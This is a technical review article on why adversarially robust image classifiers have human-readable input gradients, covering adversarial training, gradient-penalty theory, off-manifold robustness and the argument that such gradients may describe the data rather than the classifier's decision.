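# Human-readable features in adversarially robust models: what they show about what a model has learned

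## What robust image classifiers show, and what is in dispute

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all current ones are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary network assign a wrong label, but researchers can train networks to resist such changes. A plot of the pixels that most affect a resistant network's output shows edges and outlines of the object, while the same plot for an ordinary network looks like static. Researchers still disagree about why the plots differ and how much this reveals about what the network has learned.

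### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each represented as 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers and outputs one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. During training, a loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal parameters, to lower the average loss.

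The *input gradient* measures how fast, and in which direction, an output of the model (a class score, a probability or the loss) changes as each pixel changes. It contains one number for every number in the image, so researchers can display it as an image. They can also follow it by moving the original image a little way along the gradient, computing the gradient again at the new image, and repeating.

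An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The *perturbation budget*, written as epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give 8/255 as the most common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An L2 budget of 3, common for ImageNet, allows a change of less than 1% of the brightness range per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

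The effect of a change to an image depends on the change's direction as well as its size. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that random noise has to be very strong before it alters a typical network's answer. The decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, lies far from an image in most directions and very close in a few, and an attack finds one of those few. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack might always exist.

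### The adversarial training objective

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which means training on the worst perturbation that an attack can find within the budget around each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

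Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The average over that distribution is $\mathbb{E}$, the network's weights are $\theta$, and the loss is $L$. The perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $\Delta$ is the set of all changes within the budget, for instance those with an L2 norm of at most ε. Ordinary training minimises the same average with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

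The formula nests one problem inside another. In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues solve this approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the budget and repeatedly uses the input gradient to move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the image outside the allowed set, PGD returns it to the nearest allowed point. In the outer problem, the trainer changes $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. Training alternates between the two problems.

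This objective affects the input gradient because the attack that produces the training images follows that gradient, and the network can lower its loss only by limiting how much the attack raises it. The objective makes no reference to people, objects or how the gradient looks.

The method works, but it lowers accuracy on clean, unaltered images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared two copies of ResNet-50, a common architecture, on ImageNet. The *standard model*, trained on unaltered data, classified 76.13% of clean images correctly and 0.13% under attack with an L2 budget of 3. The *robust model* scored 57.90% and 35.16%. Robust models have improved a great deal since. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four ImageNet classifiers,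 the best of which classifies 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under a strong set of attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The two budgets use different norms, so only the clean figures are directly comparable.

### Three observations about robust models

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues first raised the puzzle in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that keeps only broad animal classes such as "dog" and "insect". To display the gradients for the photographs, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that matter to a viewer.

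Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradient in the direction of higher loss, far past the training budget. For Restricted ImageNet, the L2 budget was 1 in training and 40 for these pictures. A standard network's picture was a noisy copy of the original, while a robust network's picture often looked like a member of another class. The word "adversarial" hardly fits a change that really alters the picture's class, and they note that nobody could train against so large a budget. Training constrains the model within a distance of 1, so the recognisable structure at 40 needs explaining. They described the gradient experiments as only exploratory.

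*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) used the term *perceptually aligned gradient*, which later work has kept. It refers to an input gradient in which people recognise relevant parts of the object, or which, when followed, turns an image into a recognisable member of a class. Such gradients also appear in newer work on attacks that reconstruct private training images. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

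Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate pictures. They drew a blurry random seed from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the images of one class, then used 60 steps of PGD to raise a robust classifier's score for that class, keeping the image within an L2 distance of 40 from the seed. The results were varied and easy to recognise, although the classifier had been trained only to label images. They used the same basic step to fill in missing regions of photographs, turn horses into zebras and sharpen low-resolution pictures.

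On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures reached an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when a separate network classifies the pictures with confidence. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures do well because they are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to transfer from one network to another. However, the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better pictures. The classifier was also only 45% accurate, so a network can produce a recognisable picture of a class and still misclassify many photographs. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, a generator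 that builds a picture by removing noise step by step, and reports better pictures than with an ordinary classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues looked inside the network instead of at its output. They took the activations of the second-to-last layer as the network's representation $R(x)$ of an image, chose a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, and searched for the change $\delta$ that minimises

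$$\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

With a standard network, the search ends at a picture that still looks like the source, even though its representation nearly equals the target's. With a robust network, the picture comes to look like the target, even when the search starts from pure noise or the target belongs to a class absent from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to maximise one component of the representation at a time. With standard networks, this produced patterns without clear meaning. In robust networks, maximising the same component produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the component most also showed that feature. They could label some components, such as "stripes" and "red limbs", and add the corresponding features to photographs.

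Engstrom and colleagues argue that these results are not just a by-product of the model's insensitivity to small changes. When they limited how much the search could change the source image, they could not get close to the target's representation until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. They take this to suggest that two images need similar content to have similar robust representations. The result gives their argument some support, since training constrains the model only within its own limit. But a representation that responds only weakly to any pixel change would also require a large change to the image, whatever it encoded, so the final image's resemblance to the target is better evidence than the size of the change. The success with unfamiliar classes is also ambiguous, because a layer can preserve the appearance of an object that the network has no class for.

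### Two readings

Tsipras and colleagues also offered an explanation for their observation. People do not react to tiny pixel changes, so a model that has learned to ignore them shares this invariance with human vision. The model can no longer use faint patterns that predict the label but that people ignore, so it has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. Engstrom and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as imposing a "human prior" on the features a model can learn. If they are right, readable gradients are a sign that the model has learned semantic structure.

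The rival explanation is that the readable features come from the training objective. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input, which smooths the gradient and filters out much of its content regardless of what the model has understood. What remains may look like an object simply because natural images have that structure. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, describes both positions: some researchers hold that adversarial training makes a classifier learn more high-level features, while others conjecture that it restricts gradients to lie closer to the *data manifold*, the low-dimensional set of pixel arrays on or near which natural images lie.

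A 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret gives this second group some support. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes it as showing that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Noisy gradients are therefore poor evidence that a standard model has learned nothing sensible, and the order in a robust model's gradients may come largely from the training rule. The same paper adds that a robust model's gradients are harder to alter this way, because the attack inside the training loss depends on them. Earlier, in 2019, Kaur and colleagues had called the root cause unclear, and in 2020 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treated the idea that robust models are close to human intuition as a hypothesis that still needed confirmation.

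Both readings can be true, because a gradient can be readable as a result of the training objective and still carry information about what the model has learned. The budget in adversarial training is the same for every class, and nothing in it distinguishes a zebra from a horse. If following the gradient towards "zebra" adds stripes, the stripes have to come from the weights, which can only have acquired them from the data. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point about their horse and zebra pictures, arguing that a model must have learned a feature before anyone can use the model to manipulate it. It remains open whether the information in the gradient concerns the model's decisions or photographs in general, and whether it concerns objects or the textures and colours that go with them.

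### Readable, faithful, human-like, semantic

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four claims about a feature as one. A feature is *readable* if people recognise it, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model uses. It is *human-like* if the model's responses match people's, and *semantic* if it tracks the object's identity and not just local patterns.

Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only on horses and zebras, then used it to try to turn an image of a zebra into one of a horse. The conversion failed, and the model appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. That feature is human-readable, and the model seems to have relied on it, but it is not semantic because the sky is not part of a horse.

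The gradient of a standard network is faithful in a narrow sense, because a small step along it changes the output as predicted, but people see only noise in it. Conversely, a picture may be readable without being faithful. Before robust models were common, researchers obtained recognisable pictures from standard networks by building assumptions about natural images into the search. Engstrom and colleagues object that one then cannot easily tell how much of the picture comes from the model and how much from the assumptions. On the claim that robust classifiers are human-like, Reznik and colleagues found them close to chance at predicting people's choices on images designed to make those classifiers disagree.

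### What "alignment" means here

Papers in this field often call robust models "human-aligned", meaning that the models' gradients, features or answers match human perception. In AI safety, "aligned" usually means something much broader, that a system's behaviour matches human intentions and values.

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception", arguing that in both cases people want a certain behaviour over an exponentially large space of possible inputs. To measure how far one standard CIFAR-10 network falls short of that behaviour, they sampled images that it assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied along roughly 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The network is therefore confident about an enormous number of images that people would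 not place in the class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer excess dimensions, but even the most robust remained far from the figure for real photographs.

Matching human perception is less like matching human intentions than the shared word suggests, because people can agree on the label of a photograph far more easily than on what they want from a general-purpose system. Salvatore and colleagues use the comparison mainly to warn that if a decade of work has not matched human perception on small pictures, matching human intentions across all images and text may be even harder.

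## Why penalising sensitivity makes gradients follow the data

A short calculation shows that, for small perturbation budgets, training on worst-case perturbations amounts to penalising the size of the input gradient. This penalty may explain why robust models have readable gradients, if it mostly removes the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold. Researchers have proved that it does so in simple models, but for real networks they have only measurements.

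### From worst-case training to a gradient penalty

If an attacker changes an image $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$$

The last term multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker wants the $\delta$ within the budget that makes this sum largest. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best choice is a step of length ε along the gradient, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L2 norm. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Both cases fit one formula:

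$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the *dual norm*, a vector's largest dot product with any vector of norm one. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore means minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient.

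*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this result with a weight of ε/2, because it averages the loss on clean and attacked images. Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only the attacked images, so its weight is ε. For L2 attacks, the penalty matches double backpropagation, a technique Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

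The formula is exact only for infinitesimally small changes. For changes of realistic size, the curvature of the loss could matter more than its slope, but experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the slope still matters more. They also found that a simple gradient penalty helps protect networks against multi-step attacks.

The L2 penalty depends only on the gradient's length. A gradient that traces a dog and one that looks like static get the same penalty if they are equally long, so the formula alone does not explain why the penalty changes what the gradient looks like.

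### A two-pixel example

Suppose a linear classifier gives a two-pixel image the score $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The input gradient is the weight vector $(w_1,w_2)$ at every image. The training set has one image of each class, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and training ends with the weights $(2,3)$.

The second pixel is zero in both images, so $w_2$ has no effect on the loss and training never changes it. Its value of 3 is left over from the random initialisation. The classifier still labels both images correctly, with scores of 2 and −2, but the distance from each image to the decision boundary is only

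$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{13}}\approx 0.55$$

Starting from $(1,0)$, the nearest point on the boundary is about $(0.69,-0.46)$. The smallest attack therefore changes the second pixel more than the first, although the second pixel never varies in the data.

If we now penalise the squared length of the gradient, $w_1^2+w_2^2$, training reduces $w_2$ to zero, because shrinking it lowers the penalty without changing the classification loss. Shrinking $w_1$ raises that loss, because the first pixel separates the classes. The distance to the boundary becomes 1, the largest possible for these two images, and the gradient lies along the line through the data. Adversarial training has the same effect. For perturbations with L2 norm up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case score of the image $(1,0)$ is $w_1-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, which rises as $w_2$ shrinks.

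Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for small neural networks. Their data lie on a flat subspace of the space of all inputs, and they train the first of two layers. Training changes the part of each weight vector that lies along the subspace and leaves the orthogonal part at its random starting value. With $d$ pixels, $\ell$ directions orthogonal to the data, and $k$ of $m$ hidden units active, the orthogonal part of the input gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

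$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

This part of the gradient grows with the number of unused directions. Melamed and colleagues also show that, with enough unused directions, a single direction orthogonal to the data can flip the label of any data point. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights multiplies the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at every training step of size $\eta$, so they decay towards zero.

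Starting from smaller random weights also helps. When Melamed and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, the networks became harder to attack off the data subspace, but attacks within it worked about as well as before.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove a related result for two-layer networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. The gap between the number of pixels and the dimension of the data does not hurt accuracy on clean samples, but it makes the network more vulnerable to perturbations off the data manifold. Photographs do have many directions in which they barely vary. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance. But the set of natural images is curved, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

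### Alignment with the image and tilted boundaries

In the two-pixel example, 0.55 is also the cosine of the angle between the image $(1,0)$ and the gradient $(2,3)$. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, built an early explanation on this coincidence. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, the distance from an image to the boundary always equals

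$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2}$$

They call this quantity the *alignment* of the gradient with the image. Among equally bright images, a greater distance to the boundary therefore means a gradient that looks more like the image. A similar equality holds for common networks without bias terms (constants added within each layer), if one estimates the distance from the slope at the image and uses the difference between the two competing class scores. With bias terms, there is only an upper bound, which can be loose.

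Etmann and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with double backpropagation at different strengths. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet model, however, they found no correlation between alignment and distance across images, which they attribute to the strong non-linearity of ImageNet networks. The explanation therefore describes an average trend across models and cannot predict which images will have readable gradients. Alignment also depends on the encoding of colour and brightness, and it measures likeness to the whole image, including the background.

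Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, came closer to the later theory. They built on Tanay and Griffin's idea that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, as the leftover weight of 3 tilts the boundary in the two-pixel example. Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it would point from one class towards the other and stay near the data. They confirmed this on a toy problem with two elongated clouds of points, where training against a stronger attack removed more of the tilt.

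Kim and colleagues trained a generative model on each of three datasets of small real images and used it to reconstruct adversarial examples. The model can only produce images near those it has learned, so the distance between an image and its reconstruction indicates how far the image lies from the manifold. On all three datasets, attacks on robust networks produced images closer to the manifold than attacks on standard networks, and stronger adversarial training reduced the distance further.

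Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gradients reflect what the network uses. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the gradient, blanked out the top 10% to 90%, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. They repeated the test with the lowest-ranked pixels, whose removal should reduce accuracy only slightly if the ranking is good. The gradients' scores rose with the strength of adversarial training in all but one of the combinations tested, and fell as the accuracy of the original network rose.

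They conclude that adversarial training makes gradients better descriptions of the network's internal representation. But the test measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, so it shows only that the highlighted pixels carry information about the label, not that the original network relied on them. For example, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the pixels in a set of digits using only the shape of the data manifold, with no reference to any classifier. This ranking beat every gradient-based method on the same kind of test.

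### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turned these ideas into a general theory. The *tangent space* at an image $x$ on the data manifold is the set of directions in which a small step leads to another plausible image. The matrix $P_x$ projects any vector onto the tangent space, and $P_x^\perp$ keeps the part orthogonal to that space. The off-manifold part of random noise $u$ is $u_{\text{off}}=P_x^\perp u$.

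They define two ratios for a model output $f$. A model is *$\rho_1$-off-manifold robust* if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\le\rho_1$$

The left side compares the effect of the off-manifold noise with the effect of all the noise. A model has *$\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients* if

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\le\rho_2$$

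This is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. It is zero if the gradient lies entirely along the manifold.

By Theorem 1, the two ratios are equal in the limit of small Gaussian noise. Small noise $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, so if each pixel's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared change is about $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. With only the off-manifold noise, it is about $\sigma^2\lVert P_x^\perp\nabla f\rVert^2$, and dividing this by the first value gives the second ratio. In the two-pixel example, both ratios are 9/13, or about 0.69, before the penalty and zero after it. For larger noise, the result needs an extra assumption about curvature, because a step off a strongly curved manifold may land on another part of it.

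Theorem 2 concerns the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, an ideal model that assigns every class its true probability given the image. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a *signal*, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a *distractor*, the pixels that carry none. In a photograph of a bird, the bird is the signal and the background is the distractor, if the background does not help distinguish the classes. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the rest statistically independent of the label. The *signal manifold* is the data manifold restricted to these pixels.

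The theorem states that the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. The proof writes the gradient for class $i$ as

$$\nabla\log p(y{=}i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}i)-\sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}j)$$

Each term $\nabla\log p(x\mid y)$ is the *score* of a density and points towards more probable images of a class. It is unrelated to the class scores that a network outputs. Srinivas and colleagues assume that these terms lie in the tangent space, so their combination does too. The score on the distractor pixels is the same for every class, and the class probabilities add up to one, so the subtraction leaves zero there.

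The last step needs a stronger condition than the definition of a distractor provides. Suppose one pixel records the object's brightness plus some glare, and another records only the glare. The second pixel is independent of the label, so it counts as a distractor, but the best classifier subtracts it from the first and therefore has a nonzero gradient at that pixel. The theorem holds if the distractor gives no further information about the label once the signal is known.

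"Signal" also means anything that predicts the label. The blue sky that Santurkar and colleagues' classifier seemed to associate with horses would count as signal if horses appeared under blue skies more often than zebras did. Srinivas and colleagues note that a dataset with many diverse classes may have no distractor, because even the background then carries some information about the class. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. The theorems do not establish this, because they do not refer to human perception.

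### Why an even penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Common robustness objectives do not distinguish between directions on and off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments why the resulting models do. One begins by splitting a gradient penalty of strength $\lambda$ into two parts, which simply add up because they are at right angles:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}}f\rVert^2\Big]+\lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}}f\rVert^2$$

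A classifier has to change its output somewhere between one class and another, so reducing the on-manifold gradient eventually raises the loss $\ell$. The training images all lie on the manifold, so training can remove the off-manifold gradient without raising the loss. This argument assumes that a network can adjust the two parts independently, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be exact when the signal manifold differs from the data manifold. It leads to a testable prediction that robustness along the manifold should reduce accuracy.

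The other argument covers linear models. If we train one with a penalty on its squared weights, its weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training images, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. If the images lie in a linear subspace, so does $w$, and changing an input in a direction orthogonal to that subspace doesn't affect the output. This extends the two-pixel result to any number of dimensions. It is a theorem for linear models, but deep networks are far from linear.

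### Measurements and the three regimes

Srinivas and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet18. They used four training methods: a gradient penalty, adversarial training under an L2 budget, random noise added to the images (as in randomized smoothing), and a penalty on output changes under noise. They varied the strength of each method over a wide range and repeated the main experiments with ten random seeds.

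To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. The directions in which the reconstruction moves as these numbers vary span a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then projected random noise onto the tangent space or its complement, scaled it to a fixed size, and measured how much adding it to the image changed the classifier's output.

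They needed a separate measure of how readable the gradients were. Ideally, they would have compared each classifier's gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but that classifier is unknown. Instead, they used a diffusion model's estimate of the score of the data density and compared it with each classifier's gradient using LPIPS. This metric compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network, and it matches human judgements of similarity well.

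The results followed the same pattern across the training methods:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient's likeness to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, falling as training gets stronger | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below the on-manifold level | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
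| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

With little or no robustness training, the models were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. Stronger training first pushed off-manifold sensitivity below on-manifold sensitivity, and only then affected on-manifold behaviour. Once on-manifold sensitivity began to fall, accuracy fell with it, as the trade-off argument predicts. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet, the gradients' similarity to the score also rose and then fell. In a test with digits and an irrelevant letter, the robust model was relatively less sensitive to noise on the letter than the standard model.

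The peak in the middle makes sense if a gradient has on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Moderate training removes the off-manifold part, which looks like noise, and keeps the sensitivity that the classifier needs. Stronger training has little left to remove except sensitivity to real differences between images. In the two-pixel example, a stronger penalty would shorten the gradient without changing its direction, because the data vary in a single direction. Natural images vary in many directions, and a very strong penalty probably keeps only the coarsest distinctions. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that a model should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, since some changes to an image change the correct answer.

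An earlier experiment by Bordt and colleagues avoided having to estimate the manifold. They generated 1,024-pixel images of digits from ten numbers each, so they knew the tangent space exactly. On average, the tangent part made up 0.31 of the gradient's length in a standard model and 0.68 in an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. In the standard model, this fraction rose quickly early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented the decline.

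Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare the tangent and orthogonal parts of such attributions, which are maps of each pixel's importance to the output. In 600 comparisons, people chose the tangent part as more structured 580 times and never chose the orthogonal part. This links the geometry directly to human perception, at least for digits.

### What the theory leaves unproved

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust models to generate alternative versions of images, treats the theory as settled and cites it as the mechanism behind those models' readable gradients. It says Srinivas and colleagues showed that gradients must lie approximately in the tangent space when a classifier is trained to be more robust off the manifold than on it. But standard adversarial training isn't designed to produce that difference, because it limits perturbations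 equally in every direction.

Theorem 1 cannot fill this gap because it shows only that a model's gradients lie along the manifold if and only if the model is robust off the manifold. It does not explain why ordinary robustness training produces such models, and Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous explanation. They suggest that someone might prove their trade-off argument under simplifying assumptions about the model. For now, the evidence consists of the linear case, the results for two-layer networks on flat data, and the measurements.

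The measurements also show that the effect is partial. In Bordt and colleagues' robust model, the tangent fraction of 0.68 corresponds to only about 46% of the gradient's squared length. More than half of the squared length therefore still lay off the manifold, compared with about 90% in the standard model.

The claim that off-manifold directions can be removed without losing useful information may also be wrong. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap along the manifold, so the best classifier has to use off-manifold directions to separate them. Ordinary training learns these directions very slowly and stops with a vulnerable boundary. Here, a penalty on off-manifold sensitivity would remove useful information along with irrelevant sensitivity, which might explain some of the accuracy that robust models lose.

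A more basic problem is that a gradient can follow the manifold without describing the classifier's decision. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, though it is unrelated to any model. They also trained networks on random labels and concluded that a network learns some properties of the manifold independently of the labels. A gradient with the texture of natural images is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

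Srinivas and colleagues' measure of readability has the same weakness. The formula behind Theorem 2 gives the ideal classifier's gradient as a difference between scores, so whatever the classes share cancels out. The score itself still contains those shared parts, including the background, so a gradient that reproduced the whole photograph could rate highly on the measure.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten class outputs, taken before the softmax, and compared the sum with a diffusion model that uses no labels. By Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result, adding the same function of the image to all ten outputs can change this sum arbitrarily without changing any predicted probability. Srinivas and colleagues obtained similar results when they compared the gradient of the predicted class alone with a diffusion model that uses labels, but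 the same addition would change that gradient too.

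## Whether the gradients describe the data or the decision

A gradient that looks like a dog may show what photographs of dogs look like without showing what the classifier relies on to recognise a dog. The strongest theoretical argument that readable gradients are an artefact rests on this distinction and starts from a property of the softmax function.

### One function added to every class score

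Researchers call the class scores that enter the softmax *logits*. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for an image $x$, the probability of that class is

$$p(y{=}i\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can vary from image to image. We can therefore add any function $g(x)$ to all the logits without changing the probabilities, predictions or loss, but doing so changes the gradient of every logit by $\nabla g(x)$.

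Take a classifier for two-pixel images with logits $f_A(x)=x_1$ and $f_B(x)=-x_1$, and add $g(x)=10x_2$ to both. For the image $(1,1)$, the values are:

| Quantity | Original classifier | With $g$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 1 and −1 | 11 and 9 |
| Probabilities of A and B | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Gradient of A's logit | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the loss, if A is correct | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.24, 0) |

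Anyone who read the altered logit gradient as a map of importance would conclude that the second pixel matters ten times as much as the first, although the second pixel has no effect on the probabilities. In a full-sized image, $g$ could be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that form a picture of a face. The face would then appear in the gradient of every logit, including the one for "truck".

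The loss gradient does not change, because it combines the logit gradients in a way that cancels $g$:

$$\nabla L_i=-\nabla f_i+\sum_j p_j\,\nabla f_j$$

The probabilities $p_j$ add up to one, so the sum contributes one $\nabla g$, which the term $-\nabla f_i$ cancels, leaving the loss gradient unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues' original pictures showed loss gradients, so the shift cannot account for what they show. It does undermine later studies that measured logit gradients.

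Adversarial training does not protect against the shift. The worst-case loss depends only on loss values, and adding $g$ changes none of them, so the altered model is exactly as robust as before. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* says that a robust model's gradients are harder to alter, but this can be true only of loss gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret also describe altering loss gradients by adding a very fine ripple to the loss. A sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient at each pixel by up to 10. Robustness does not strictly rule this out, since the ripple also raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.001. Robustness does limit the average slope over longer distances. If the loss can rise by no more than 0.1 within a distance of 1, its average upward slope along any straight line of that length is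 at most 0.1. A gradient penalty limits the ripple more directly, because it applies to the slope at each training image.

The ripple is a mathematical illustration, and Srinivas and Fleuret do not show that training produces one. They also raise the more practical problem that a network's loss gradient is close to zero when the network is very confident and correct, so noise left over from training can easily dominate the gradient.

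### The density hidden in the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, give the freedom to add $g$ a useful interpretation. They read the logits as describing how probable each combination of image and label is:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_y \exp f_y(x)}{Z}$$

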